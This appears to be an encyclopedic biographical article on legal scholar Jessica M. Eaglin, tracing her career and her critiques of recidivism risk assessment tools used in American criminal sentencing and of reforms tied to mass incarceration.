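# Jessica M. Eaglin's career and her path to the study of sentencing algorithms

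## Education, early legal work and the first articles on sentencing, to 2013

Jessica M. Eaglin is an American legal scholar and a professor at Cornell Law School. She writes on criminal sentencing, mainly on the statistical tools that courts use to predict whether someone will offend again. Critical Race Digital Studies, a website on race and technology, lists her as a leading expert on algorithms in sentencing. She came to the subject through her interest in the size of the American prison population. States adopted predictive tools partly to reduce prison overcrowding, and Eaglin was already criticising this approach in 2013, three years before algorithms in the courtroom became a public controversy. In *Racializing Algorithms* (2023), she still treats the tools as a response to mass incarceration, but also objects to the two usual proposals for dealing with them, adjusting them and abolishing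 them.

### Sentences, prisons and risk scores

In the United States, the legislature sets a range of punishments for each offence. After a conviction, the trial judge chooses within that range based on the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and the traditional purposes of punishment (retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation, which means keeping the offender away from the public). The judge's discretion varies greatly by time and place. For most of the twentieth century, as Eaglin explains in *Against Neorehabilitation* (2013), sentences were usually indeterminate, meaning that the judge imposed a broad term and a parole board later decided when the prisoner was fit for release. From the 1970s, many states turned to determinate sentences. Under "truth-in-sentencing" laws, prisoners serve at least 85% of the term, and mandatory minimums set the shortest sentence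 a judge can impose. The federal courts also have guidelines, advisory since 2005, which recommend longer sentences for people with longer criminal records.

These changes helped to produce mass incarceration. Eaglin adopts the sociologist David Garland's definition of the term, which covers both the number of prisoners and their concentration among poor Black men in cities. State and federal prisons held fewer than 200,000 people in 1970, after half a century of little change. By 2010 the country was incarcerating 731 people per 100,000, and Black Americans, about 12% of the population, made up more than 40% of state prisoners.

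A risk assessment tool takes facts about a person and estimates how likely that person is to reoffend. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, lists age, employment history and prior record among the usual inputs, and notes that judges in many states consult such a tool when deciding the length of a sentence. Drug use, education, money troubles, mental health and friends with criminal records are also common inputs. The estimate is based on how other people with similar traits behaved. Suppose that, of a thousand past offenders who were young, jobless and twice convicted, six hundred were arrested again within two years. A new defendant who fits that description gets a high score, whatever he goes on to do. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess built such a tool for parole decisions in Illinois, using twenty-two variables, including the nationality of the prisoner's father. California's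 version counted race until 1979.

### Training and first posts

Eaglin studied literature and law, not a technical field. She earned a BA in 2005 from Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, and a law degree and an MA in 2008 from Duke University, according to Indiana University Maurer School of Law, where she later taught. Her BA was in English and her MA in literature, according to *Jessica Eaglin*, her author page on the news site Truthout.

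She began her career as a litigation associate at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, a large New York law firm. She also clerked for Judge Damon J. Keith of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest and upper South. Clerks research cases for a judge and help draft opinions. She then taught federal sentencing law and civil rights law as a visiting assistant professor at California Western School of Law in San Diego. Her published biographies give no dates for these jobs, but she held all three between 2008, when she graduated, and 2013.

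Eaglin probably moved from California Western to the Brennan Center for Justice in New York around the middle of 2013. The author note in *Against Neorehabilitation* lists her at California Western, and a footnote cites a web page she consulted on 27 May 2013. A second article, current as of the same month, already lists her as counsel at the Brennan Center. The repository's cover sheet for *Against Neorehabilitation* names Indiana University as her employer, but that reflects a later job.

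### *Against Neorehabilitation*

When Eaglin wrote the article, states had begun to reduce their prison populations for the first time in three decades, mostly because they had run out of money. Corrections cost the country $52 billion in 2008, and states paid $47 billion of it. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population by 38,000 to 46,000 because overcrowding had made decent medical care impossible. Scholars worried that cuts made in an emergency would not outlast it. Several proposed rehabilitation as the theory that could make the cuts permanent, but Eaglin thought this particular kind of rehabilitation would fail.

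Rehabilitation had been the official theory before. Prisons were supposed to treat offenders and release them when they were ready. In the 1970s critics on the left attacked the system as arbitrary and racially discriminatory, while critics on the right thought it soft. Both could point to a 1974 essay by Robert Martinson, which concluded that treatment programmes did not reduce recidivism. Martinson withdrew that conclusion in 1979, with little effect. The theory that won out was what the legal scholar Jonathan Simon calls "total incapacitation", the idea that prison is the right response to anyone who poses any risk at all. The notorious example is California's three-strikes law, under which Leandro Andrade received a life sentence for shoplifting videotapes worth about $150.

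Eaglin calls the revived form of rehabilitation "neorehabilitation". Eric Miller, another law professor, had coined the word in 2009 for the approach of drug courts, and Eaglin extended it to a broader style of reform that combines evidence-based programmes with predictive tools. States fund the programmes only if research shows that they lower reoffending, and officials use the tools to decide who gets into a programme or out of prison. The old model aimed to improve the prisoner, but she argues that the new one treats some offenders in order to manage the risk they pose to everyone else as cheaply as possible.

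Eaglin finds the model in three reforms. At least thirty-six states had introduced or revived early release. In 2003, for instance, Washington raised the maximum sentence reduction prisoners could earn from a third to half if their crimes were nonviolent and a validated tool had rated them low-risk. Participants got out 63 days sooner on average. Illinois had tried early release without such a tool. Officials quietly released people after a few weeks, and the state suspended the scheme after the press found out and some of those released faced new charges. In 2012 it brought early release back with risk assessment. Eaglin reads the contrast as a sign of how much political protection the tools give. The contrast is slightly shaky, since Washington's legislature let its law lapse in 2010.

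Her second category is parole revocation, which returns people to prison for breaking the terms of their release. Texas put $240 million into treatment and other alternatives instead of spending $2 billion on new prisons. California made its counties responsible for many less serious offenders and encouraged the counties to use rehabilitation programmes. Drug courts, the third category and the purest example, offer addicted defendants supervised treatment in place of prison. Miami set up the first in 1989, and by 2013 there were more than 2,700.

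Eaglin's opponents had a good case, and she reports a fair amount of it. Mary Fan, a law professor, called for "rehabilitation pragmatism", a version of rehabilitation theory that would need evidence of its results and value for money. Fan thought that this evidence would also correct the old system's worst fault, the nearly unchecked discretion of judges and parole boards. Roger Warren supported the wider use of actuarial tools and could cite a survey in which 79% of respondents agreed that many offenders can turn their lives around. J.C. Oleson endorsed evidence-based sentencing and went further than most, arguing that courts could constitutionally count even race as a predictor. Research gave these writers some support, and its findings could appeal to both conservatives and liberals. Reviews of treatment programmes found average reductions in recidivism of between 10% and 40%, and a California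 study put the cost of drug court at $3,000 per offender, compared with $14,000 for incarceration.

Eaglin first objects that the reforms select the wrong people. Programmes that must show results at low cost tend to choose participants who would probably have stayed out of trouble anyway, but research has found that the highest-risk offenders gain the most from treatment because they have the most room to improve. Drug courts illustrate both problems. In one study, 55% of the people whom courts had referred to treatment had used their main drug fewer than three times in the preceding month, while many serious addicts could not get in because of an earlier conviction. Prisoners serving life sentences, who rarely reoffend if released, are not even considered.

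Eaglin admits in a footnote that it is odd to use evidence-based research to attack evidence-based policy. She answers that the research does not settle who deserves a chance, and that policymakers have made that judgement without saying so. This seems right, but Fan or Warren could reply that a state could use the same scores to send its riskiest prisoners to treatment first. The three reforms instead try to use the scores to pick people who are both the safest to release and the most in need of help, which is hard to do because those are mostly different people.

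The second objection concerns race and is aimed at the predictive tools themselves. Designers had dropped race from the inputs, but criminal history, usually the most heavily weighted input, partly reflects where the police have looked for crime. Employment, education and income also track disadvantage. Eaglin borrows the idea of a "ratchet effect" from Bernard Harcourt's 2007 book *Against Prediction*. In a prison population of 100 Black and 100 white drug offenders with the same rate of addiction, a tool that diverted 60 of the white prisoners and 30 of the Black ones would cut the population by almost half but raise the Black share from 50% to 64%. Those prisoners' records would then feed into the next round of predictions. Eaglin also fears that the tools would lend scientific authority to the public's association of Blackness with crime.

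Reformers had suggested programmes designed for minority participants. Eaglin doubts that a movement founded on saving money would pay for them. She cites a pilot in Iowa in which 39.8% of participants finished successfully, compared with 46% in the ordinary programme, and the median stay was 112 days instead of 64. She writes that the tools "potentially" widen racial disparities, and this caution is warranted. She has some evidence that white defendants benefit more from drug courts, but no before-and-after figures from a state that adopted a risk tool at sentencing. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect was unknown in 2013.

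Her last objection is that the model distorts people's idea of justice. If the state offers treatment as a second chance, people start to see failure as a new offence. Two studies in New York City found that people who failed drug court typically got sentences two to five times longer than those of defendants who had gone through the ordinary courts. Leniency for some also tends to come with harsher punishment for others. South Carolina's 2010 reform act abolished mandatory minimums for simple drug possession, but it also classified twenty-four more crimes as violent and extended life without parole to more repeat offenders.

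She adds the case of Terrance Graham, a Florida teenager who received a light sentence for an armed burglary and took part in another robbery within six months of his release. A judge then sentenced him to life in prison, telling him he had thrown away a great opportunity. The average term for armed burglary in Florida was under nine years. The case involved no drug court or risk score, so it illustrates an attitude to second chances that is much older than neorehabilitation.

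The same part of the article contains a more technical argument, also from Harcourt, that prediction can increase crime. Longer sentences for people whom a tool marks as high-risk may deter them, but if the state concentrates its punishment on that group, everyone else faces less of it. If the others respond more strongly to the threat of punishment than the high-risk group does, their additional crimes will outnumber those the policy prevents. The effect on crime therefore depends on how both groups respond to punishment, but the tools measure only how likely each person is to offend.

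Eaglin concludes that neorehabilitation and total incapacitation are "two sides of the same coin". She traces both to selective incapacitation, a theory of the 1980s whose advocates hoped to cut crime by identifying the small number of people who commit most of it and imprisoning them for longer. Total incapacitation kept the reliance on prison but stopped selecting whom to imprison. Neorehabilitation selects again, but officials now look for the few people who are safe enough to release. Under both, prison remains the normal place for an offender. She therefore predicts that the new policies might hold the prison population steady but would not reduce it far, because a large reduction would require fewer admissions and shorter terms for ordinary prisoners as well as the easiest cases.

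She objects to making the reforms permanent but stops short of condemning them outright, saying it is unclear whether they do more harm than good when prisons are so full and budgets so tight. The article also largely treats the tools as finished. She asks what goes into them and whom they sort, but says little about their designers' choices, which became her subject at Indiana.

### The Indiana bill

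The second article, *Neorehabilitation and Indiana's Sentencing Reform Dilemma* (2013), came out of a 2013 conference at Valparaiso University in Indiana, well before Eaglin had a job in the state. In it, she tests the theory on a failed 2011 bill. Indiana's prison population had grown from 20,125 to 28,322 between 2000 and 2010, and a report commissioned by the governor, Mitch Daniels, attributed the growth to the incarceration of too many low-level offenders. The bill proposed lighter penalties for small drug and theft offences, and the use of risk assessment to set the level of supervision for people on probation.

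Prosecutors fought the bill by disputing who was in prison. They complained that the report left out the figures for 2009 and 2010, when growth had slowed. Later they pointed to a study by researchers at Indiana University, which found that prisoners in the lowest class of felony had an average of five earlier convictions. Eaglin thinks this dispute was beside the point because both sides assumed that only low-level offenders should be spared prison, so nobody had to ask whether the sentences for everyone else were too long. She also notes that repeat offenders may respond better to treatment than first-time offenders do.

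Meanwhile, an amended version of the bill would have required people convicted of robbery, battery, rape and several other crimes to serve about 85% of their sentence. Most Indiana prisoners could leave after serving 50%, but the stricter rule already applied to certain child molestation offences. By one estimate, the state would have needed three new prisons under the amended bill. Daniels threatened a veto, and the legislature let the bill die.

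Eaglin took some hope from that outcome, since it meant a state could refuse to lengthen many people's sentences in exchange for mercy to a few. But Daniels refused because the amended bill would no longer save money. The concern with cost that Eaglin blames for so much in neorehabilitation had, in this case, stopped the longer sentences. Her hope was also provisional, because a new bill before the legislature in April 2013 contained several mandatory minimums and would have ended release at the halfway point for everyone.

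## Counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, to 2015

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, named after the Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr. Its staff publish research, argue for changes in the law and bring lawsuits. They work on criminal justice, elections, the courts and national security. The Justice Program, which Inimai Chettiar was directing by 2015, deals with mass incarceration.

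Eaglin was counsel in that programme. According to her HuffPost contributor biography, she researched the wider costs of mass incarceration and led litigation to reduce the number of people behind bars, though the biography names no case. She also taught an undergraduate seminar on mass incarceration at Yale. Her short piece "Moving Beyond Mandatory Minimums" appeared in a Brennan Center collection from around 2013. She was probably still at the Center in April 2015, since the author note in *Improving Economic Sanctions in the States* (2015) lists her as counsel there and the footnotes cite web pages she checked that month. She therefore stayed about two years.

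### The dispute of August 2014

By the summer of 2014 several states, including Pennsylvania and Virginia, used risk assessments before sentencing. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a bill that would sort federal offenders into low, medium and high risk and let some of them shorten their time. Horwitz reported in *Eric Holder Warns of the Risk of Using Risk Assessment Data* (2014) that the Justice Department had called basing sentences on data a "dangerous concept" in a report to the US Sentencing Commission, the independent agency that sets sentencing policy for the federal courts. On 1 August Attorney General Eric Holder gave the same warning to a meeting of defence lawyers in Philadelphia, in a speech the department published as *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* (2014).

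Holder supported some uses of prediction. He praised CompStat, the New York police's system for allocating officers with crime data, and said that risk assessments had helped parole boards for years. He also approved of letting federal prisoners earn time off by completing programmes that lowered their risk scores. But he worried about using scores at the "front end", where a judge sets the sentence. Those scores would draw on education, socioeconomic background and neighbourhood, and so "may exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities". He wanted sentences to depend on the crime, its circumstances and the defendant's record, not on possible future crimes.

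Holder's speech was milder than Horwitz's report that he opposed the use of data analysis in sentencing. Holder asked the Commission to study the practice, hoped it could serve both public safety and racial justice, and suggested blending it with the certainty of punishment that truth-in-sentencing had offered. His distinction between the front end and the back end is less sharp than it sounds, because a parole board that relies on a score also decides how long someone stays in prison.

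Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued Holder's side more forcefully in a New York Times opinion article on 10 August, *Sentencing, by the Numbers* (2014). At least twenty states had adopted the practice, she wrote, and some required judges to consider a score in every case. She thought punishment should depend on what defendants had done, but the scores also counted whether they were young, unmarried, out of work or related to people with convictions. In a risk score, some of these facts point towards a longer sentence, though they might ordinarily count in a defendant's favour.

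Supporters hoped that judges would use the scores to keep low-risk people out of prison. Starr answered that judges, especially elected ones, would feel pressure to be harsh with anyone labelled high-risk, and that even a tool used only for leniency would reserve that leniency for the relatively privileged. She also thought the practice almost certainly unconstitutional. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the state had argued that a man on probation became more likely to commit crimes when he lost his job, but the Supreme Court refused to let Georgia classify him as dangerous by "lumping him together with other poor persons".

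Starr accepted that judges have always guessed at future risk and that statistics might improve the guess. She proposed basing scores on past and present conduct, and perhaps on other things within a defendant's control. She saw no persuasive evidence that the social variables added much accuracy once a tool counted criminal conduct.

The same day, Richard Kopf, a federal trial judge in Nebraska, called Holder's view "naive and manifestly wrong" in a post on his blog, *Like the ostrich that buries its head in the sand* (2014). Kopf also wanted fewer people in prison, and he considered empirical risk assessment the most important part of the reform movement. He quoted J.C. Oleson's list of fifteen predictors of recidivism, which includes race and gender, and asked why a rational system that cared about public safety would not use them freely. When a reader suggested he was only being provocative,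 Kopf denied it but added that a score should be just one part of the decision. Within days he had put forward another list of predictors with race crossed off, according to *Better to be Sentenced by Ostrich or Pigeon?* (2014), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice. The blog's author thought race was too easy a target.

Kopf accused Holder of ignoring the truth, but Holder's objection can stand even if the predictions are true. A trait can predict rearrest accurately and still be an unfair reason to imprison someone for longer. Kopf dismissed that concern as "vague notions" of equality and fairness without arguing the point. He had a stronger argument against leaving predictors out, since a less accurate score will keep more harmless people in prison or release more dangerous ones. The size of that effect depends on whether Starr was right that the social variables add little, and neither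 of them gave a figure. Kopf (2015) returned to the subject in the April *Federal Sentencing Reporter*, pointing out that American agencies had used actuarial instruments to supervise offenders as early as 1923.

Eaglin joined the debate on 21 August with *May the Odds Be (Never) in Minorities' Favor?* (2014), a Huffington Post article also carried by the Brennan Center. She wrote that Holder was "right to be concerned", because many of the inputs are proxies for inequalities that fall hardest on minorities. As in 2013, she began with criminal history. Black Americans made up 13% of the population and used drugs at about the same rate as other groups, but accounted for 31% of drug arrests. Other inputs had the same problem. One in nine Black children had an incarcerated parent, compared with one in 57 white children, and Black and Latino job applicants with clean records fared no better than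 white applicants just out of prison.

Eaglin borrowed Starr's image of Holder swimming against a "powerful current", but the two disagreed about criminal history. Starr, like Holder, considered it a legitimate basis for a sentence, while Eaglin saw it as a major source of the racial skew. A tool rebuilt along Starr's lines would therefore keep the input that troubled Eaglin most. Her earlier point that criminal records partly reflect policing also weakens Kopf's appeal to the truth, although she did not press it against him.

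The rest of her article is about which decisions should use prediction. She wrote that Kentucky had had "great success" with tools that estimate before trial whether a defendant will appear in court. A sentencing judge has to decide, for example, whether two years or four would better serve the purposes of punishment. At best, a risk tool estimates whether the person is likely to reoffend, which is a related but different question. This is a good argument against treating a score as a sentence, but a weaker one against consulting a score, because incapacitation is one of the purposes of punishment and a judge who wants to incapacitate someone needs some kind of forecast.

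Her praise for Kentucky is also hard to reconcile with *Against Neorehabilitation*. Her 2013 objection to criminal history as an input applies to any tool that counts it, including pretrial tools, and in 2014 she did not say why the racial skew should matter less before trial. She also wrote that policymakers were "successfully applying" evidence-based practices in other parts of the system, including parole, though a year earlier she had criticised the use of risk tools for early release. She may have thought a pretrial tool worth its faults if it got people out of jail, but she does not make that case in the article. She did not ask for a ban, and ended by calling the Sentencing Commission's decision to seek more information a wise one.

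### Fines and fees

*Bearden* is also central to *Improving Economic Sanctions in the States*, which Eaglin wrote for a 2014 symposium of the *Minnesota Law Review*. The man in the case still owed $550 of a fine and restitution when Georgia jailed him. The Supreme Court held that a judge may not automatically revoke probation when someone has made all reasonable efforts to pay. Eaglin found that courts often ignored this rule while states charged defendants for more and more. At least 43 states could bill them for a public defender, 41 for room and board while incarcerated and 44 for probation or parole. The share of people leaving prison who owed fees rose from 25% in 1991 to 66% by 2004, and later estimates ran as high as 85%. Among men who had been in prison, white men earned about $12,000 a year on average and Black men less than $9,000. Someone who could not pay might run up interest,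 lose a driving licence or go back to jail. A 2008 study in Rhode Island found that locking up debtors often cost the state more than they owed.

The American Law Institute, a body that drafts model laws, was then revising the sentencing part of its Model Penal Code. The new draft would abolish fees that merely fund the justice system, put payments to victims first, and bar any financial penalty that left an offender without enough for "reasonable living expenses and family obligations". Eaglin supported these changes but thought the last standard too vague, since courts already judged ability to pay in different ways. Some looked at a defendant's present means, some predicted future earnings, and others considered the question only after a missed payment. She proposed collecting better information on these debts and creating agencies to tell people what they owed and why. She doubted that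 the new code would work while courts depended on the money, and her abstract concluded that states would have to change punishment "for more than just cost-cutting reasons". She had made much the same complaint about early release and drug courts in 2013.

### The report on jails

On 25 June 2015 the Brennan Center published *Reducing Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Jails*, by Eaglin and Danyelle Solomon. The Center's announcement, *New Report* (2015), linked it to the recent controversies in Baltimore, Ferguson, Staten Island and Charleston. Baltimore's police commissioner, Anthony Batts, wrote the foreword. The recommendations drew on advice from 25 criminal justice leaders, including police officers and prosecutors, whom the Center had brought together in October 2014.

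Eaglin explained the choice of jails in a July interview with RealClearPolicy, *The Racial Disparities of Local Jails*. Local authorities run jails, which hold people awaiting trial and people serving less than a year. Almost everyone who goes to prison passes through jail first, so a disparity that begins there can grow at each later stage. She also noted that about 11.4 million people go through jails every year, while 1.5 or 1.6 million are in prison. This comparison overstates the scale of jails relative to prisons, because the first figure includes everyone who passes through in a year and the second includes only people held at one moment. According to figures in her article on fines, jails held about 730,000 people on a single day in 2013, less than half the prison total.

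One of the main recommendations was to limit detention before trial. Eaglin said that people held before trial were two or three times more likely to receive a prison sentence than people who were released, and that their prison terms were twice as long and their jail terms three times as long. People also lose jobs and income while detained, which makes it harder for them to stay within the law afterwards. Some of the gap in sentences could arise because judges are more likely to detain people who face serious charges, and she did not say in the interview how far the research had accounted for this.

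A court that wants to detain fewer people needs a way to choose whom to release. Eaglin had praised Kentucky's tools for this purpose ten months earlier, but neither she nor Chettiar mentioned risk scores in the interview. They instead proposed using data to judge the police and the courts rather than defendants. If 60% of the people arrested in a town are Black and only 15% of its residents are, Eaglin said, something is wrong, but the totals do not show where. She wanted each jurisdiction to trace the gap to particular policies and to judge its success by whether the gap closed. Chettiar wanted police departments to aim to reduce arrests and imprisonment as well as crime.

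The authors also recommended more public defenders for people facing misdemeanour charges and training against racial bias throughout the system, and they wanted prosecutors to prioritise serious and violent offences. They proposed local task forces because police, prosecutors and judges measure success differently and seldom share information. They also urged police and courts to rely less on fees and seized property. When the interviewer asked what would replace the money, Eaglin suggested grants from bodies such as the MacArthur Foundation and said that the cost of collecting debts cancelled out the income. Her second answer is better because a foundation grant is a poor substitute for a permanent budget.

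None of these changes needed a new law, so they avoided the kind of fight that had defeated Indiana's bill in 2011. The roundtable had also agreed on diverting people suspected of low-level crimes as early as possible. Chettiar thought this could "dramatically reduce" the incarcerated population and its racial disparities. Eaglin had argued in 2013 that reforms confined to the easiest cases would not shrink the prison population much. Diversion works better for jails, which hold many people on minor charges. But about two-thirds of the people behind bars were in prisons, where her objection still applied.

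## Indiana University and the articles on risk assessment tools, to 2022

Eaglin left the Brennan Center in 2015 for the Indiana University Maurer School of Law in Bloomington, where she taught criminal law, evidence and federal sentencing. She started as an associate professor and spent the 2017–18 academic year at Princeton as a fellow in law and public affairs. She was still an associate professor in January 2021 and later became a full professor. The Maurer School named her a Harry T. Ice Faculty Fellow in January 2022.

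In *The Drug Court Paradigm* (2016), she again criticised reformers for concentrating on low-level, nonviolent drug offenders, and warned that heavy supervision can make it harder for people to rebuild their lives. Her next major article was about the people who build risk assessment tools.

### *Constructing Recidivism Risk*

Most of the tools courts used at the time were checklists, some of which a probation officer could complete by hand. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin (2017) examined developers' manuals and technical reports to see how they had built the tools. She concluded that developers must settle questions that legislators and judges have debated for decades, and that they usually do so without guidance from the law.

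Developers begin by choosing a group of people with past arrests or convictions. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati built one of Ohio's tools from data on 681 adults referred to probation, in a study that covered 14 of the state's 88 counties. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission used data from four of its state's 67 counties. The company Northpointe used 30,000 case records for COMPAS, a commercial tool with customers in several states. The tool then compares each defendant with the people its developers chose, wherever he lives. Developers also have to clean the records. If a file states that a 27-year-old man has just finished a 100-year sentence, one researcher may assume he served ten years, another may assume one year, and a third may drop him from the data.

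Tool designers then have to define recidivism as something they can count. It could be a conviction, a charge, an arrest or a return to prison for missing an appointment with a probation officer. Most use arrests. The Cincinnati team had also collected data on convictions, but chose arrests largely because waiting for cases to finish would have made the study longer. The designers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a Canadian tool, counted new charges for violent offences, as well as acts inside institutions that their research assistants thought would have led to charges outside. The prediction period also varies, from one year for Ohio's tools to about two for COMPAS and five for the Canadian guide.

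An arrest requires only probable cause, and it stays in the data even if prosecutors drop the case or the person turns out to be innocent. States disagree about whether a judge may consider conduct that never led to a conviction. Eaglin notes that Minnesota excludes it, yet agencies there have recommended sentences using a tool that counts prior arrests. Indiana bars judges from using acquittals but lets them consult the same tool, whose arrest count may include cases that ended in acquittal. This is some of her best evidence because the conflict with state law is direct and does not depend on any theory of justice.

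The choice of predictors raises similar problems. The Canadian guide has twelve, including trouble in elementary school and whether the person lived with both parents until sixteen. COMPAS has fifteen, including one about leisure. Some developers start from research on recidivism, but Pennsylvania's looked at the factors other tools used and took whatever was available in their own data. Many tools follow Burgess's 1928 method and give each factor one point, while others give more weight to stronger predictors. Developers now agree that the two methods predict about equally well. Counting the same event more than once also gives it more weight. Pennsylvania's draft tool counted arrests and convictions separately, even for the same offence, and prior arrests made up almost 40% of the score.

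Developers cannot choose predictors by statistics alone. Race and gender both correlate with recidivism, but developers generally leave race out on ethical and constitutional grounds and often keep gender. The federal sentencing guidelines, while they were binding, excluded or restricted most of the personal factors that risk assessment tools use. Eaglin found no sign that any developer had consulted a state's sentencing rules when choosing predictors, though she admits that secrecy makes this hard to check.

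Finally, the developer has to turn a probability into a label. A 10% chance of rearrest could be low, medium or high risk, depending on where the developer puts the cut-off points. A low cut-off catches more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who will not. Missing someone who will reoffend harms future victims, while wrongly labeling someone high risk takes some freedom from a harmless person, so the developer must decide how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other. By default, Northpointe avoids this decision by dividing a reference sample into ten groups of roughly equal size. "High risk" then means riskier than most of the sample, so some people will be in the top group even if hardly anyone in the sample is dangerous.

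Eaglin illustrates these choices with two people convicted of theft. X is a Black man of 25 who lives in a city with a high crime rate and left school to look after his pregnant girlfriend. Y is a white woman of 40 from a quiet rural area. She has a drug addiction and used to shoplift, but the shops never called the police. Eaglin gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose that 30% of people like X and 18% of people like Y are rearrested within two years. With a cut-off of 25%, only X is high-risk. At 15% both are, and at 35% neither is. Now suppose the tool predicts reconviction instead, and prosecutors drop many of the cases that follow arrests in X's neighbourhood. If 10% of people like X and 12% of people like Y are reconvicted, only Y is high-risk with a cut-off of 11%.

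### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually defend a tool with validity studies. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5, and most tools get between 0.6 and 0.8. Researchers also check calibration, which means that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should go on to reoffend. Eaglin points out that a tool can pass both tests while using facts that state law forbids, or while predicting an event that nobody should be punished for.

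The pursuit of accuracy can also change what a tool predicts. Eaglin imagines a sample of 10,000 people in which 45 commit murder. A tool that predicted no murders would be right more than 99% of the time but miss every murderer. Developers therefore often predict a more common event, such as any violent offence or any arrest. That gives them enough cases to study, but a judge may care far more about a future assault than a future misdemeanour. The Cincinnati researchers later made a separate tool for misdemeanours because judges had asked for more detail.

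By then the news organisation ProPublica had drawn wide attention to the question of race with "Machine Bias", its May 2016 analysis of COMPAS. Its reporters found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool was more likely to label Black defendants high-risk, and among those who did, it was more likely to label white defendants low-risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were rearrested at about the same rate. Both findings can be true because, if the police rearrest one group more often, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups will generally give that label to a larger share of the first group's members who do not reoffend.

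Eaglin traced the dispute back to the decision to predict arrests. She had argued since 2013 that criminal records partly reflect policing, and so do the rearrests that a tool predicts. She went further, writing that the use of arrests makes it "impossible" for Black defendants not to be classified as high-risk more often. That is true only as long as arrest rates differ by race and the tool predicts them accurately. Predicting convictions instead would not necessarily close the gap, because most convictions begin with an arrest. It is easier to accept her more modest claim that someone has to decide how much equality to give up for accuracy, and that a company that sells predictions is poorly placed to do it.

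Eaglin also argued that the tools fit badly with the purposes of punishment. In 2014 she had argued that a judge cannot tell from a forecast of reoffending whether to impose two years or four. She now added that even a judge who wants only to protect the public needs to know how a particular sentence would change the defendant's behaviour, and no tool she examined came close to estimating that. She developed the point in a symposium essay, *Predictive Analytics' Punishment Mismatch*. She wrote that statistics helped baseball teams because everyone agreed that the aim was to win, but most states let judges choose among four purposes of punishment, and most tools do not specify which one they serve.

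### Her proposals for public control

In 2017, Eaglin wanted the public to make the choices that developers of risk assessment tools were making, but she did not ask for a ban on the tools. She organised her proposals around three obstacles, using terms from the information scholar Jenna Burrell.

The first is secrecy. In 2015 Nicholas Diakopoulos, a journalism professor at the University of Maryland, asked agencies in the fifty states for documents about their tools. Nine states refused because a private company owned the information. Eaglin would require developers to reveal where their data came from and which factors they used, though not necessarily the algorithm itself. She would also require states to specify which tool their courts use, ideally after a period of public comment. Many legislatures had told judges to consider risk without choosing a tool, so courts used whatever tool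 the corrections department already had.

Her second group of measures deals with access, because publishing technical details does little for people who cannot interpret them. States would explain the possible definitions of recidivism and invite comment on them. Developers would publish the racial breakdown of their risk categories and the share of high-risk people who actually reoffend. Government agencies would always set the cut-offs, and developers would stop supplying default ones. Virginia's legislature had already done something similar when it asked for a tool that would divert the lowest-risk 25% of certain offenders from prison.

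The third obstacle is that people often do not know what a score is for. Eaglin wanted each state to announce which purpose of punishment its tool would serve before choosing the tool, and to forbid tools built for other purposes. If the announced purpose was incapacitation, officials could no longer present the tool as a way to reduce mass incarceration.

Pennsylvania is her main example of public control. Its commission published reports as it worked, and citizens formed a task force to follow the project. The developers had found that a defendant's home county predicted recidivism. They dropped this factor after public criticism, even though the commission thought this would weaken the predictions. Outsiders can therefore change a tool, but they may not change much, since the revised version kept age, gender and prior arrests.

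A more serious problem is that voters might choose the harsher option. Elected legislatures passed the three-strikes laws and mandatory minimums that Eaglin had spent years criticising, and nothing in her proposal would stop them from choosing a very low cut-off. She writes of "the communities where the tool will be applied", but the state makes the rules, and the neighbourhoods most defendants come from are usually a minority within it. Public control would make the choices visible, but it would protect equality only if enough people wanted it to.

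### Tools and the idea of punishment

Two years later Eaglin had become much less hopeful about better tools. In *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019), she urged lawmakers to resist them and wrote that "fixing the tools" could not repair the harm that concerned her most. Supporters often argued that judges and parole boards have always predicted behaviour and that the new instruments merely do it better. Eaglin replied that the earlier instruments had also changed what people meant by justice, which made the new ones easier to accept.

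Her main historical example is federal parole. In the 1970s the parole board adopted guidelines that combined the seriousness of the crime with a statistical score for the risk of reoffending. Some of the same experts then worked on sentencing guidelines for judges, which kept the two-part structure but mostly replaced the risk score with criminal history. Commissions knew that age and employment also predicted recidivism but left such factors out, partly because they feared building race and class into the sentence. Eaglin takes this as evidence that states once made the technology fit their values, and she thinks they now do the reverse.

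She describes how ideas of rehabilitation, racial justice and dangerousness changed. After Martinson's essay, defenders of rehabilitation set out to prove that programmes lowered recidivism. Success came to mean a lower risk score, and close supervision could pass as help. Racial justice came to mean treating like cases alike. Guidelines reduced the differences between judges, but they treated a criminal record as a neutral fact. Dangerousness, which had suggested a threat of serious harm, merged with recidivism risk, which can include an arrest for almost anything.

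The change in the meaning of danger is the easiest to see, because a tool that predicts any arrest can give a habitual petty thief a high score. It is harder to show that technology caused all three changes. Eaglin also describes politicians who exploited the fear of crime, the growth of policing in poor areas and a general loss of faith in rehabilitation. Any of these could have changed how people thought about punishment without a scoring system. She acknowledges that many states never adopted guidelines, but she does not compare them with the states that did, which would have tested her theory. Her claim that the tools take away the language of resistance is also too strong, since Holder and Starr had put their objections into words five years earlier.

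She was similarly suspicious of other reforms. In *The Categorical Imperative as a Decarceral Agenda* (2020), she discussed the criminologist Franklin Zimring's proposal to keep whole categories of offenders out of state prisons. She warned that sorting offenders can leave in place the habit of treating social problems as crime. *The Perils of "Old" and "New" in Sentencing Reform*, from the same period, returned to the dispute over whether risk tools are a new practice or an old one.

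### Slobogin's defence and the Virginia judges

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, was among the best-known defenders of the tools. In *A Defense of Modern Risk-Based Sentencing* (2018) he argued that the tools had improved greatly and predicted better than unaided judges. He did not think accuracy was enough, so he proposed that courts test a tool for fit (whether it answers the legal question), validity and fairness. He recognised that these criteria could conflict.

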